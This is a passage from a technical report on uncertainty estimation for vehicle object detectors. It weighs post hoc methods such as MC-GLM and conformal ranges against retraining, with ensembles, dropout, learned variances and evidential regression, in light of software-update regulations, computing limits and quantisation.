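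| Extra work per frame | one backward pass per box value | ten forward passes | one density calculation | one forward pass per set of changes |

If a supplier delivers a sealed detector without its training data, only methods that alter the input images can be used. A manufacturer that trained its own detector can use any of these methods, and feature density needs by far the least computation while driving. MC-GLM is the only fast method that gives a frozen detector a full covariance for every box, but it was tested only on the sum of the nine variances, so it is not known whether the separate values for distance or speed are accurate.

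A manufacturer can use the result of any of these methods as the measure of difficulty in a conformal range. Errors on held-out data then set the scale of the range, which corrects for Laplace spreads often being too small.

Internal methods can be judged against a simple baseline that Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried, a spread that grows linearly with an object's distance and is fitted separately for each class. It needs only the detector's boxes and some labels. On familiar data, its miscalibration area was 2.4% for the camera and 4.7% for LiDAR, about as good as or better than the uncorrected variances the network learned in training. On corrupted data, the area rose to 7.4% and 9.9%, well above the 3.5% and 4.0% of the density-based correction. Zhang and colleagues did not compare MC-GLM with such a baseline. A manufacturer should do so before adding ten extra passes that take half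 a second per frame.

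## The case for leaving the deployed detector unchanged

A manufacturer that wants uncertainty estimates from cars already on the road can add a post hoc method to their detector, or it can train a new detector that estimates its own uncertainty. The argument for the post hoc method has four premises:

1. Changing validated weights undermines the evidence that developers gathered on them.
2. A post hoc method leaves the detector's predictions, and therefore that evidence, intact.
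3. A post hoc method fits the available computing time, memory and access.
4. The manufacturer loses little quality by not retraining.

Zhang and colleagues state a very strong version of the first premise, writing that once developers have tuned a detector to meet its safety constraints, "the model cannot be changed". They cite no standard or regulation for this, and the main ones allow changes.

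### Rules on changes and software updates

ISO 26262 includes a procedure for managing changes. Someone requests a change and gives a reason, and engineers analyse how it would affect safety and identify which completed documents and tests it affects. If the responsible people accept the change, the engineers carry it out, verify it and record it.

A retrained detector can go through this procedure, but the analysis saves less work than it does for ordinary code, where an engineer can often show that a change to one function cannot affect another. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so any output may change. Analysis therefore cannot show that an old detector test would still give the same result.

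UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers software updates to approved vehicles. For every update, the manufacturer has to assess:

- which other systems depend on the updated one;
- whether the update affects an approved system or the values on which its approval was based;
- whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle;
- whether the update affects anything else that the vehicle needs to operate safely.

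The manufacturer must also record that the update passed verification and validation. If a modification affects the vehicle's technical performance, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority, which can accept that the old approval still holds or ask for a new test report. The authority also assesses the manufacturer's update procedures and certifies them for at most three years at a time.

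The regulation therefore calls for checking each update for loss of evidence. Its definition of an update includes "a change of the configuration parameters", so changing the temperature that rescales a detector's scores counts as an update, as does installing nine million new weights. A post hoc method goes through the same assessment as a retrained network, and its only advantage is that some of the assessment questions are easier to answer.

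More countries are making these rules compulsory. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* (2025) set 1 June 2026 as the date for new vehicle types to comply with Regulation No. 156, and 1 June 2027 for complete vehicles. The EU explains in one of its own regulations that the rules are needed because cars require regular software updates, which may affect other approved systems.

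The UN rules of June 2026 extend the duty to the whole life of a driving system through an audited safety management system (UN News). Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, reads the draft the same way in its comments to NHTSA. It says the requirement for both a safety management system and a safety case reflects a manufacturer's need to keep documenting safety, because updates and wider operating domains can make old claims outdated.

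The UN drafting group still had system updates and thresholds on its list of future work in May, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate proposal would add provisions on software updates to 13 existing regulations, including those on automated lane keeping and driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), manufacturers could apply for separate approvals for software on cars already registered and software on new cars, and would avoid repeating tests where possible.

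American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they have no regulatory approval to extend after an update. NHTSA mostly intervenes through defect investigations once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment of safety cases so that the manufacturer isn't the only one deciding whether a system is safe enough. For now, a manufacturer that retrains its detector decides for itself how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

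### How much evidence a retrained network loses

Companies do replace networks in cars that customers already own. Tesla wrote in 2022 release notes that it had retrained all the parameters of its object detection network on newer data, with emphasis on poor visibility. It has also revised the degradation detection system that NHTSA is now investigating. Comma.ai, which sells a driver assistance device for existing cars, lists new driving models in many releases of its openpilot software.

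These examples show that updating networks is practical, but they are weak evidence that it is safe without supervision, because in both cases a driver is supposed to be watching the road. A driverless car has no driver to step in if a new network makes an error that the old one did not.

Some kinds of evidence take more work to renew than others. Tests of the detector alone are easy to repeat because developers already have the recordings and labels, and can run the new network on them without more driving.

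Anyone considering replacing a deployed detector should compare individual cases as well as averages. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the new one misses 80. The new detector might find 70 of the pedestrians that the old one missed but miss 50 that the old one found. If most of those 50 are children stepping out between parked cars, the new detector could be more dangerous despite its lower miss rate.

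Reusing the same recordings also makes a test less reliable. Suppose a test gives an inadequate detector a 5% chance of passing. If developers try 20 inadequate versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure may be lower because versions of the same network tend to fail on the same cases, but a team that retrains often still needs to keep collecting new test recordings.

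Tests of the whole vehicle are harder to repeat. If the new detector makes the car brake earlier, the old recording no longer shows what the sensors would have measured afterwards, so developers need simulation, test tracks or new drives.

Crash statistics take the longest to renew. To show with 95% confidence that injury crashes happen less than once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about three million miles without one. If the manufacturer replaces the network every two months, much of its crash record comes from software it no longer uses. Consumer Reports asks companies to report miles driven along with crashes. Reporting both for each software version would show how many miles the current version has been driven.

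A weaker version of Zhang and colleagues' premise is therefore true. If developers change the detector's weights, the measured error rates are no longer valid until they repeat the tests, which takes anywhere from a few days of computing to months of driving.

### Unchanged predictions, changed driving

An output-only method leaves the detector's boxes and classes unchanged, and its scores too if the software passes on the new ones separately. Existing test evidence about the detector therefore still applies. For example, if the detector misplaced 1% of pedestrians by more than 50 cm in a test, it would do so again on the same recordings.

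The existing evidence about the vehicle remains valid only as long as nothing acts on the new uncertainty estimate. Without that estimate, the car approaching a stationary object 30 m ahead at 15 m/s would have kept its speed. Once its planner uses the safety envelope described earlier, a standard deviation of 5 m makes it slow to 10.5 m/s. The car behind then has to react to braking that no earlier vehicle test included, and the manufacturer has to show that this is safe.

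The change in driving can even alter the detector's average error rate. Suppose the detector misplaces pedestrians in 0.5% of frames when they are within 20 m and in 2% when they are farther away. If 30% of the frames with pedestrians show them beyond 20 m, the average is 0.95%. A car that slows earlier spends more time far from pedestrians. If the share of distant frames rises to 50%, the average becomes 1.25%, although the detector has not changed. The separate rates for near and far pedestrians are still valid, which is another reason to use them in the safety case instead of the average.

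A manufacturer needs less new evidence if it lets the planner use the uncertainty estimate only to drive more cautiously. The existing evidence that the car stops for pedestrians it detects then remains largely relevant, and new tests can concentrate on unnecessary braking and on traffic behind the car. The manufacturer needs much stronger evidence if the planner may also reduce its margins. Suppose the old car always kept an extra metre from a pedestrian, and the new one keeps 3.09 standard deviations. If the estimated standard deviation is 10 cm, the margin shrinks to 31 cm, and if that estimate is too low, the new car is less safe than the old one.

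Adding software can also disturb a detector whose weights stay the same. If the two share a processor, the detector may finish later. At 50 km/h, a 10 ms delay means the vehicle travels another 14 cm before the planner receives the bounding boxes. ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in one piece of software cannot make another fail.

MC-GLM is a particular concern here because it temporarily changes the weights. Rounding may leave a weight slightly different after the software adds a tiny number and then subtracts it. If the program crashes before restoring the weights, the perturbed values could remain in place. The vehicle should therefore run MC-GLM on a second copy of the network and never write to the copy whose output the planner uses.

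A manufacturer that retrains a detector to estimate its own uncertainty must retest the detector, test the new uncertainty estimate and retest the vehicle. If it instead adds a post hoc method that informs the planner, it can skip only the detector retests, which it could largely do by replaying recordings.

The benefit is much larger if the planner does not use the estimate yet. Developers can record it in shadow mode while the fleet drives as before, and later check how often the stated ranges contained the true positions. They could also test a retrained network this way, but each car would then need to run two detectors.

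### Computing time and memory

The time available for an uncertainty estimate depends on how often the sensors produce data. On the car that recorded nuScenes, the LiDAR completed 20 sweeps a second and each of the six cameras took 12 images a second. A system that processes every sweep has 50 ms for each, and one that processes every image has 83 ms for each set of six. The uncertainty estimate has to share the processor with detection, tracking and planning during that time.

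Manufacturers rate these processors by how many trillion simple operations they can perform per second. Tesla's 2019 computer has two chips rated at about 72 each. NVIDIA rates its DRIVE Orin processor at 254 and its newer DRIVE Thor at about 1,000. Networks reach only part of the rated speed because the processor often waits for data from memory.

For illustration, suppose that a detector needs half a trillion operations per frame, processes ten frames a second and reaches 30% of the rated speed. It would use the following shares of each processor:

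| Processor | One network | Ensemble of five | MC-GLM, eleven passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Tesla chip from 2019 | 23% | 116% | 255% |
| DRIVE Orin | 7% | 33% | 72% |
| DRIVE Thor | 2% | 8% | 18% |

Under these assumptions, an ensemble can run on the newest chip but not on the oldest. A manufacturer cannot easily replace the processor in cars it has already sold, so computing limits are a much better argument for post hoc methods in an existing fleet than in a new car model.

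They also support only the post hoc methods that need few computing resources. Adding a fixed conformal margin takes one addition for each side of each box, which is negligible. MC-GLM takes more than twice as many passes as an ensemble of five and saves little memory. Five copies of the detector in Zhang and colleagues' test would take up 175 MB, about as much as the stored curvature for its final layers alone. Running only the final layers again for each draw would save time, but an ensemble whose members share the early layers could save time the same way.

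### Networks from suppliers

Many carmakers buy perception software instead of developing it. Mobileye, for example, sells chips together with its perception software. The buyer may receive an object list but no weights or training data. Without those, it cannot retrain the network or calculate the curvature that a Laplace approximation needs.

A post hoc method that works only on the outputs is then the natural choice, but the buyer faces several problems:

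- **Missing detections.** The supplier may discard detections with low scores before the buyer receives them. No threshold or correction can bring them back.
- **Overlapping data.** The buyer cannot check whether its held-out recordings resemble the supplier's training data too closely. If the supplier trained on the same public dataset, the measured errors will be too small, and so will the margins. Recordings that the buyer makes itself after the network's delivery avoid most of this problem.
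- **Unannounced changes.** A margin fitted to one version of the network may be wrong for the next. The buyer needs to know about every new version and refit the correction on the new outputs.

Regulation No. 156 helps the authorities more than the buyer. A supplier can claim that information is a trade secret, but it or the manufacturer must still give the authority, in confidence, enough information to carry out its checks. The buyer has to obtain access by contract. Asking for weak detections and each object's internal features would make better methods possible without requiring the supplier to hand over the detector's weights.

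A buyer can also run its own small detector alongside the purchased one and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This takes more development work than correcting the outputs, but the second detector may find a pedestrian that the first one missed.

### Networks in low-precision arithmetic

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers, but many vehicles run it with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which take less memory and energy. In a common 8-bit scheme, the software divides each weight *w* by a step *s* and rounds the result to a whole number:

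$$\hat w = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{127}$$

If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, the step between representable values is about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.0100 becomes 0.0118. Compressing the network therefore changes nearly all its weights. If developers validated the 32-bit version and then compressed it, their test results come from a network that is not in the car, so the first premise of the argument applies to their own product.

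Rounding raises some scores and lowers others, so it can improve or worsen calibration. Developers have to fit temperatures and margins to the outputs of the compressed network. If only the final output is rounded, they can calculate the largest possible error. For example, if a detector reports distances from 0 to 100 m as an 8-bit number, the steps are 39 cm apart and rounding can move a distance by up to 20 cm. A conformal margin of 0.7 m, fitted before rounding, has to grow to 0.9 m to keep its guarantee. The error from rounding inside the network has no such simple limit, which is one reason developers often leave sensitive layers at higher precision.

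Scores have a similar problem at the low end. In the earlier braking example, the car should slow gently for anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a person. An 8-bit score between 0 and 1 has steps of 0.4%, so a probability of 0.15% rounds to zero, and the car would not slow down.

Low precision also rules out MC-GLM in its published form. The method changes each weight by a random amount multiplied by 10⁻⁷, so an 8-bit weight with a step of 0.0039 would almost always round back to its original value. All the passes would then give the same boxes, so the estimated uncertainty would be zero. A manufacturer could run the method on a 32-bit copy, but this would need much more computation and would measure the uncertainty of a slightly different network.

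### Methods that require training

The alternatives to a post hoc method differ in what they can detect and in what they cost.

A **deep ensemble** consists of several networks that developers train separately from different random starting values. Where the training data determine the answer, the networks tend to agree. Suppose five networks place a pedestrian at 24.1, 24.3, 23.9, 24.2 and 24.0 m. The standard deviation is 16 cm. If they place an unfamiliar street sweeper at 22, 24, 27, 23 and 25 m, it is 1.9 m. If each network *i* gives a distance *μ_i* and its own variance *σ_i*², the total variance is

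$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where *M* is the number of networks and *μ̄* is their average. Training and computing costs both rise in proportion to *M*. The software also has to decide which boxes from different networks belong to the same object, and errors in that step can look like uncertainty.

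**Dropout sampling** needs only one trained model, unlike an ensemble, although Zhang and colleagues write that both require training several. During training, the software switches off random parts of the network so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. In the vehicle, the software keeps doing this, runs the network perhaps ten times and measures how much the boxes vary. The main obstacle in a deployed fleet is that the detector may have been trained without dropout. Switching off parts of such a network can damage its predictions, and the variation is then a poor measure of how well the training data support them.

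**Learned box variances** come from extra outputs. Beside each box value, the network gives *u*, the logarithm of its variance. For an error *e*, Beemelmanns and colleagues train position with the negative log-likelihood introduced earlier, here written in terms of *u*:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^2 e^{-u} + u\right), \qquad u = \ln \sigma^2$$

The first term penalizes a small variance when the error is large, and the second penalizes a large variance in every case. For a group of boxes that the network cannot distinguish, the loss is lowest when the variance equals their average squared error. The vehicle gets this estimate in a single pass, so it adds very little computation.

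Training the variances and the boxes together changes the boxes. The gradient that corrects a box is *e*/*σ*², where *e* is the box's error and *σ* its predicted standard deviation. For the same error, a box with a standard deviation of 2 m gets a hundredth of the correction of one with 0.2 m, so training does less to improve the cases the network already handles poorly. Developers can avoid this by freezing the detector and training only the variance outputs, which makes the method an add-on. They should then train those outputs on recordings the detector was not trained on, because its errors on its own training data are unusually small. Even so, the outputs are trained on errors for familiar objects, and nothing in the loss ensures a large variance for an unfamiliar one such as a street sweeper.

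**Evidential regression** tries to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in one pass. For each box value, the network gives four numbers: the prediction *γ*, an amount of evidence *ν*, and two more numbers, *α* and *β*, that describe the noise. The two variances are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

With *α* = 3, *β* = 0.5 and *ν* = 4, the aleatoric standard deviation is 50 cm and the epistemic one is 25 cm. But the fit to the training data depends on *β* and *ν* only through *β*(1 + 1/*ν*), which is 0.625 here. Changing to *β* = 0.125 and *ν* = 0.25 also gives 0.625, but the aleatoric standard deviation becomes 25 cm and the epistemic one 50 cm. Both versions fit the data equally well, although the first implies mostly noisy data and the second mostly missing knowledge. Training needs an extra penalty to select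 between them, so the epistemic part partly reflects how developers designed that penalty. Zhang and colleagues instead reject the method because the necessary training moves the predictions away from those of the original detector.

| Method | Training | Work per frame | Original boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | several complete networks | one pass per network, plus matching | replaced by an average, unless the ensemble runs beside the detector |
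| Dropout sampling | one network with dropout | about ten passes | normally replaced by an average |
| Learned variances | new training, or added outputs on a frozen network | one pass | kept only if the rest stays frozen |
| Evidential regression | new training or fine-tuning | one pass | changed |

A manufacturer can also keep the detector frozen and use an ensemble's spread as the measure of difficulty in a conformal range around the original box. This works even though the spread describes the ensemble's own average box, which is Zhang and colleagues' objection. The planner keeps the validated boxes, but the vehicle has to run the extra networks.

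### What retraining gains

There is good evidence that a detector does not need retraining to give calibrated confidence scores on familiar data. Some developers add a term to the training loss that penalises miscalibrated scores. In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues compared detectors trained this way with ordinary ones whose scores they corrected afterwards. On COCO, a detector corrected with isotonic regression had a D-ECE more than seven percentage points lower than one trained with a leading calibration method. The result covers only confidence scores on camera images, so it does not show that a post hoc method can match a learned variance or an ensemble in estimating the uncertainty of a box's position.

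The older evidence favours ensembles under distribution shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on images with increasing blur, noise and other corruption. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images but fell clearly behind ensembles as the corruption grew. An ensemble of about five networks was often enough. All methods, including ensembles, became worse with stronger corruption. The tests used whole images with one label each rather than objects on a road.

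Beemelmanns and colleagues recently found, in tests on driving data, that an ordinary post hoc correction fitted in good conditions cut the calibration error of the camera detector's scores on corrupted data by more than 40%. The remaining error was more than twice the error on familiar data, and they warn that such corrections fail under shift. The correction would therefore improve a vehicle's confidence scores in degraded conditions, but the vehicle could not rely on it.

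Their results for box positions show a benefit from training. The simple spread that grows with distance did better than the uncorrected learned variances on familiar camera data, but worse on corrupted data from both sensors. Learned variances can change with the contents of the image, such as snow, which a formula based on distance does not take into account. Ries and colleagues likewise got better conformal ranges by scaling them with learned standard deviations.

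The evidence on methods that use the weights is more limited. Yun and Liu reported in 2023 that their Laplace approximation gave better estimates than an ensemble on KITTI, but KITTI contains only drives in clear daylight. Zhang and colleagues compared MC-GLM with dropout sampling and the exact linearised method, but not with an ensemble or learned variances, so their results cannot show what a manufacturer gives up by not retraining.

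Training an ensemble does not remove the need for testing either. In Patel and Jung's study, thresholds on the uncertainty of a four-network ensemble still failed in some new conditions. The best results in Beemelmanns and colleagues' tests came from combining learned variances with a post hoc correction.

A manufacturer therefore loses little by leaving the detector unchanged if it needs calibrated scores in conditions like those of its held-out data, but it loses more if it needs box ranges that vary from object to object or a warning in conditions that the recordings do not cover.

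### Choosing for a particular vehicle

The argument for leaving the detector unchanged is strongest for an approved fleet with old processors and weakest for a vehicle still in development. Before validation, there is no validation evidence that a change could invalidate. Developers also have the weights and the data, and they can choose a processor powerful enough for the method they want. Training the detector to predict variances from the start then adds little work, and developers can still correct those variances afterwards.

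The case for leaving the detector unchanged is also weaker if the team updates it often. A team that retrains every two months has to renew the detector's evidence anyway, so it can include learned variances in the next version with little extra work. It also has to refit every post hoc correction after each retraining, so corrections that need only a few thousand labelled boxes are more practical than methods that require another run through the training data.

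| Situation | Choice it favours | Main reason | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's network, without weights or training data | Recalibrated scores and conformal ranges on the outputs; a second detector if the risk requires it | The buyer cannot retrain or inspect the network | Calibration and coverage on the buyer's own recordings, after every new version |
| Approved fleet with a frozen detector | A cheap post hoc method, first in shadow mode and then for more cautious driving only | Detector tests remain valid, and the processor is already fixed | Tests of the estimate; vehicle tests before the planner uses it |
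| New development | Learned variances with a post hoc correction; an ensemble if the processor allows it | There is no validated detector to protect, and box ranges respond better to difficult conditions | None yet; detector, estimate and vehicle need their first full validation |
| Frequent updates | Learned variances in each new version, with a correction that developers can refit automatically | The manufacturer already has to repeat the detector tests | All detector and calibration tests, with fresh recordings; vehicle tests wherever driving may change |
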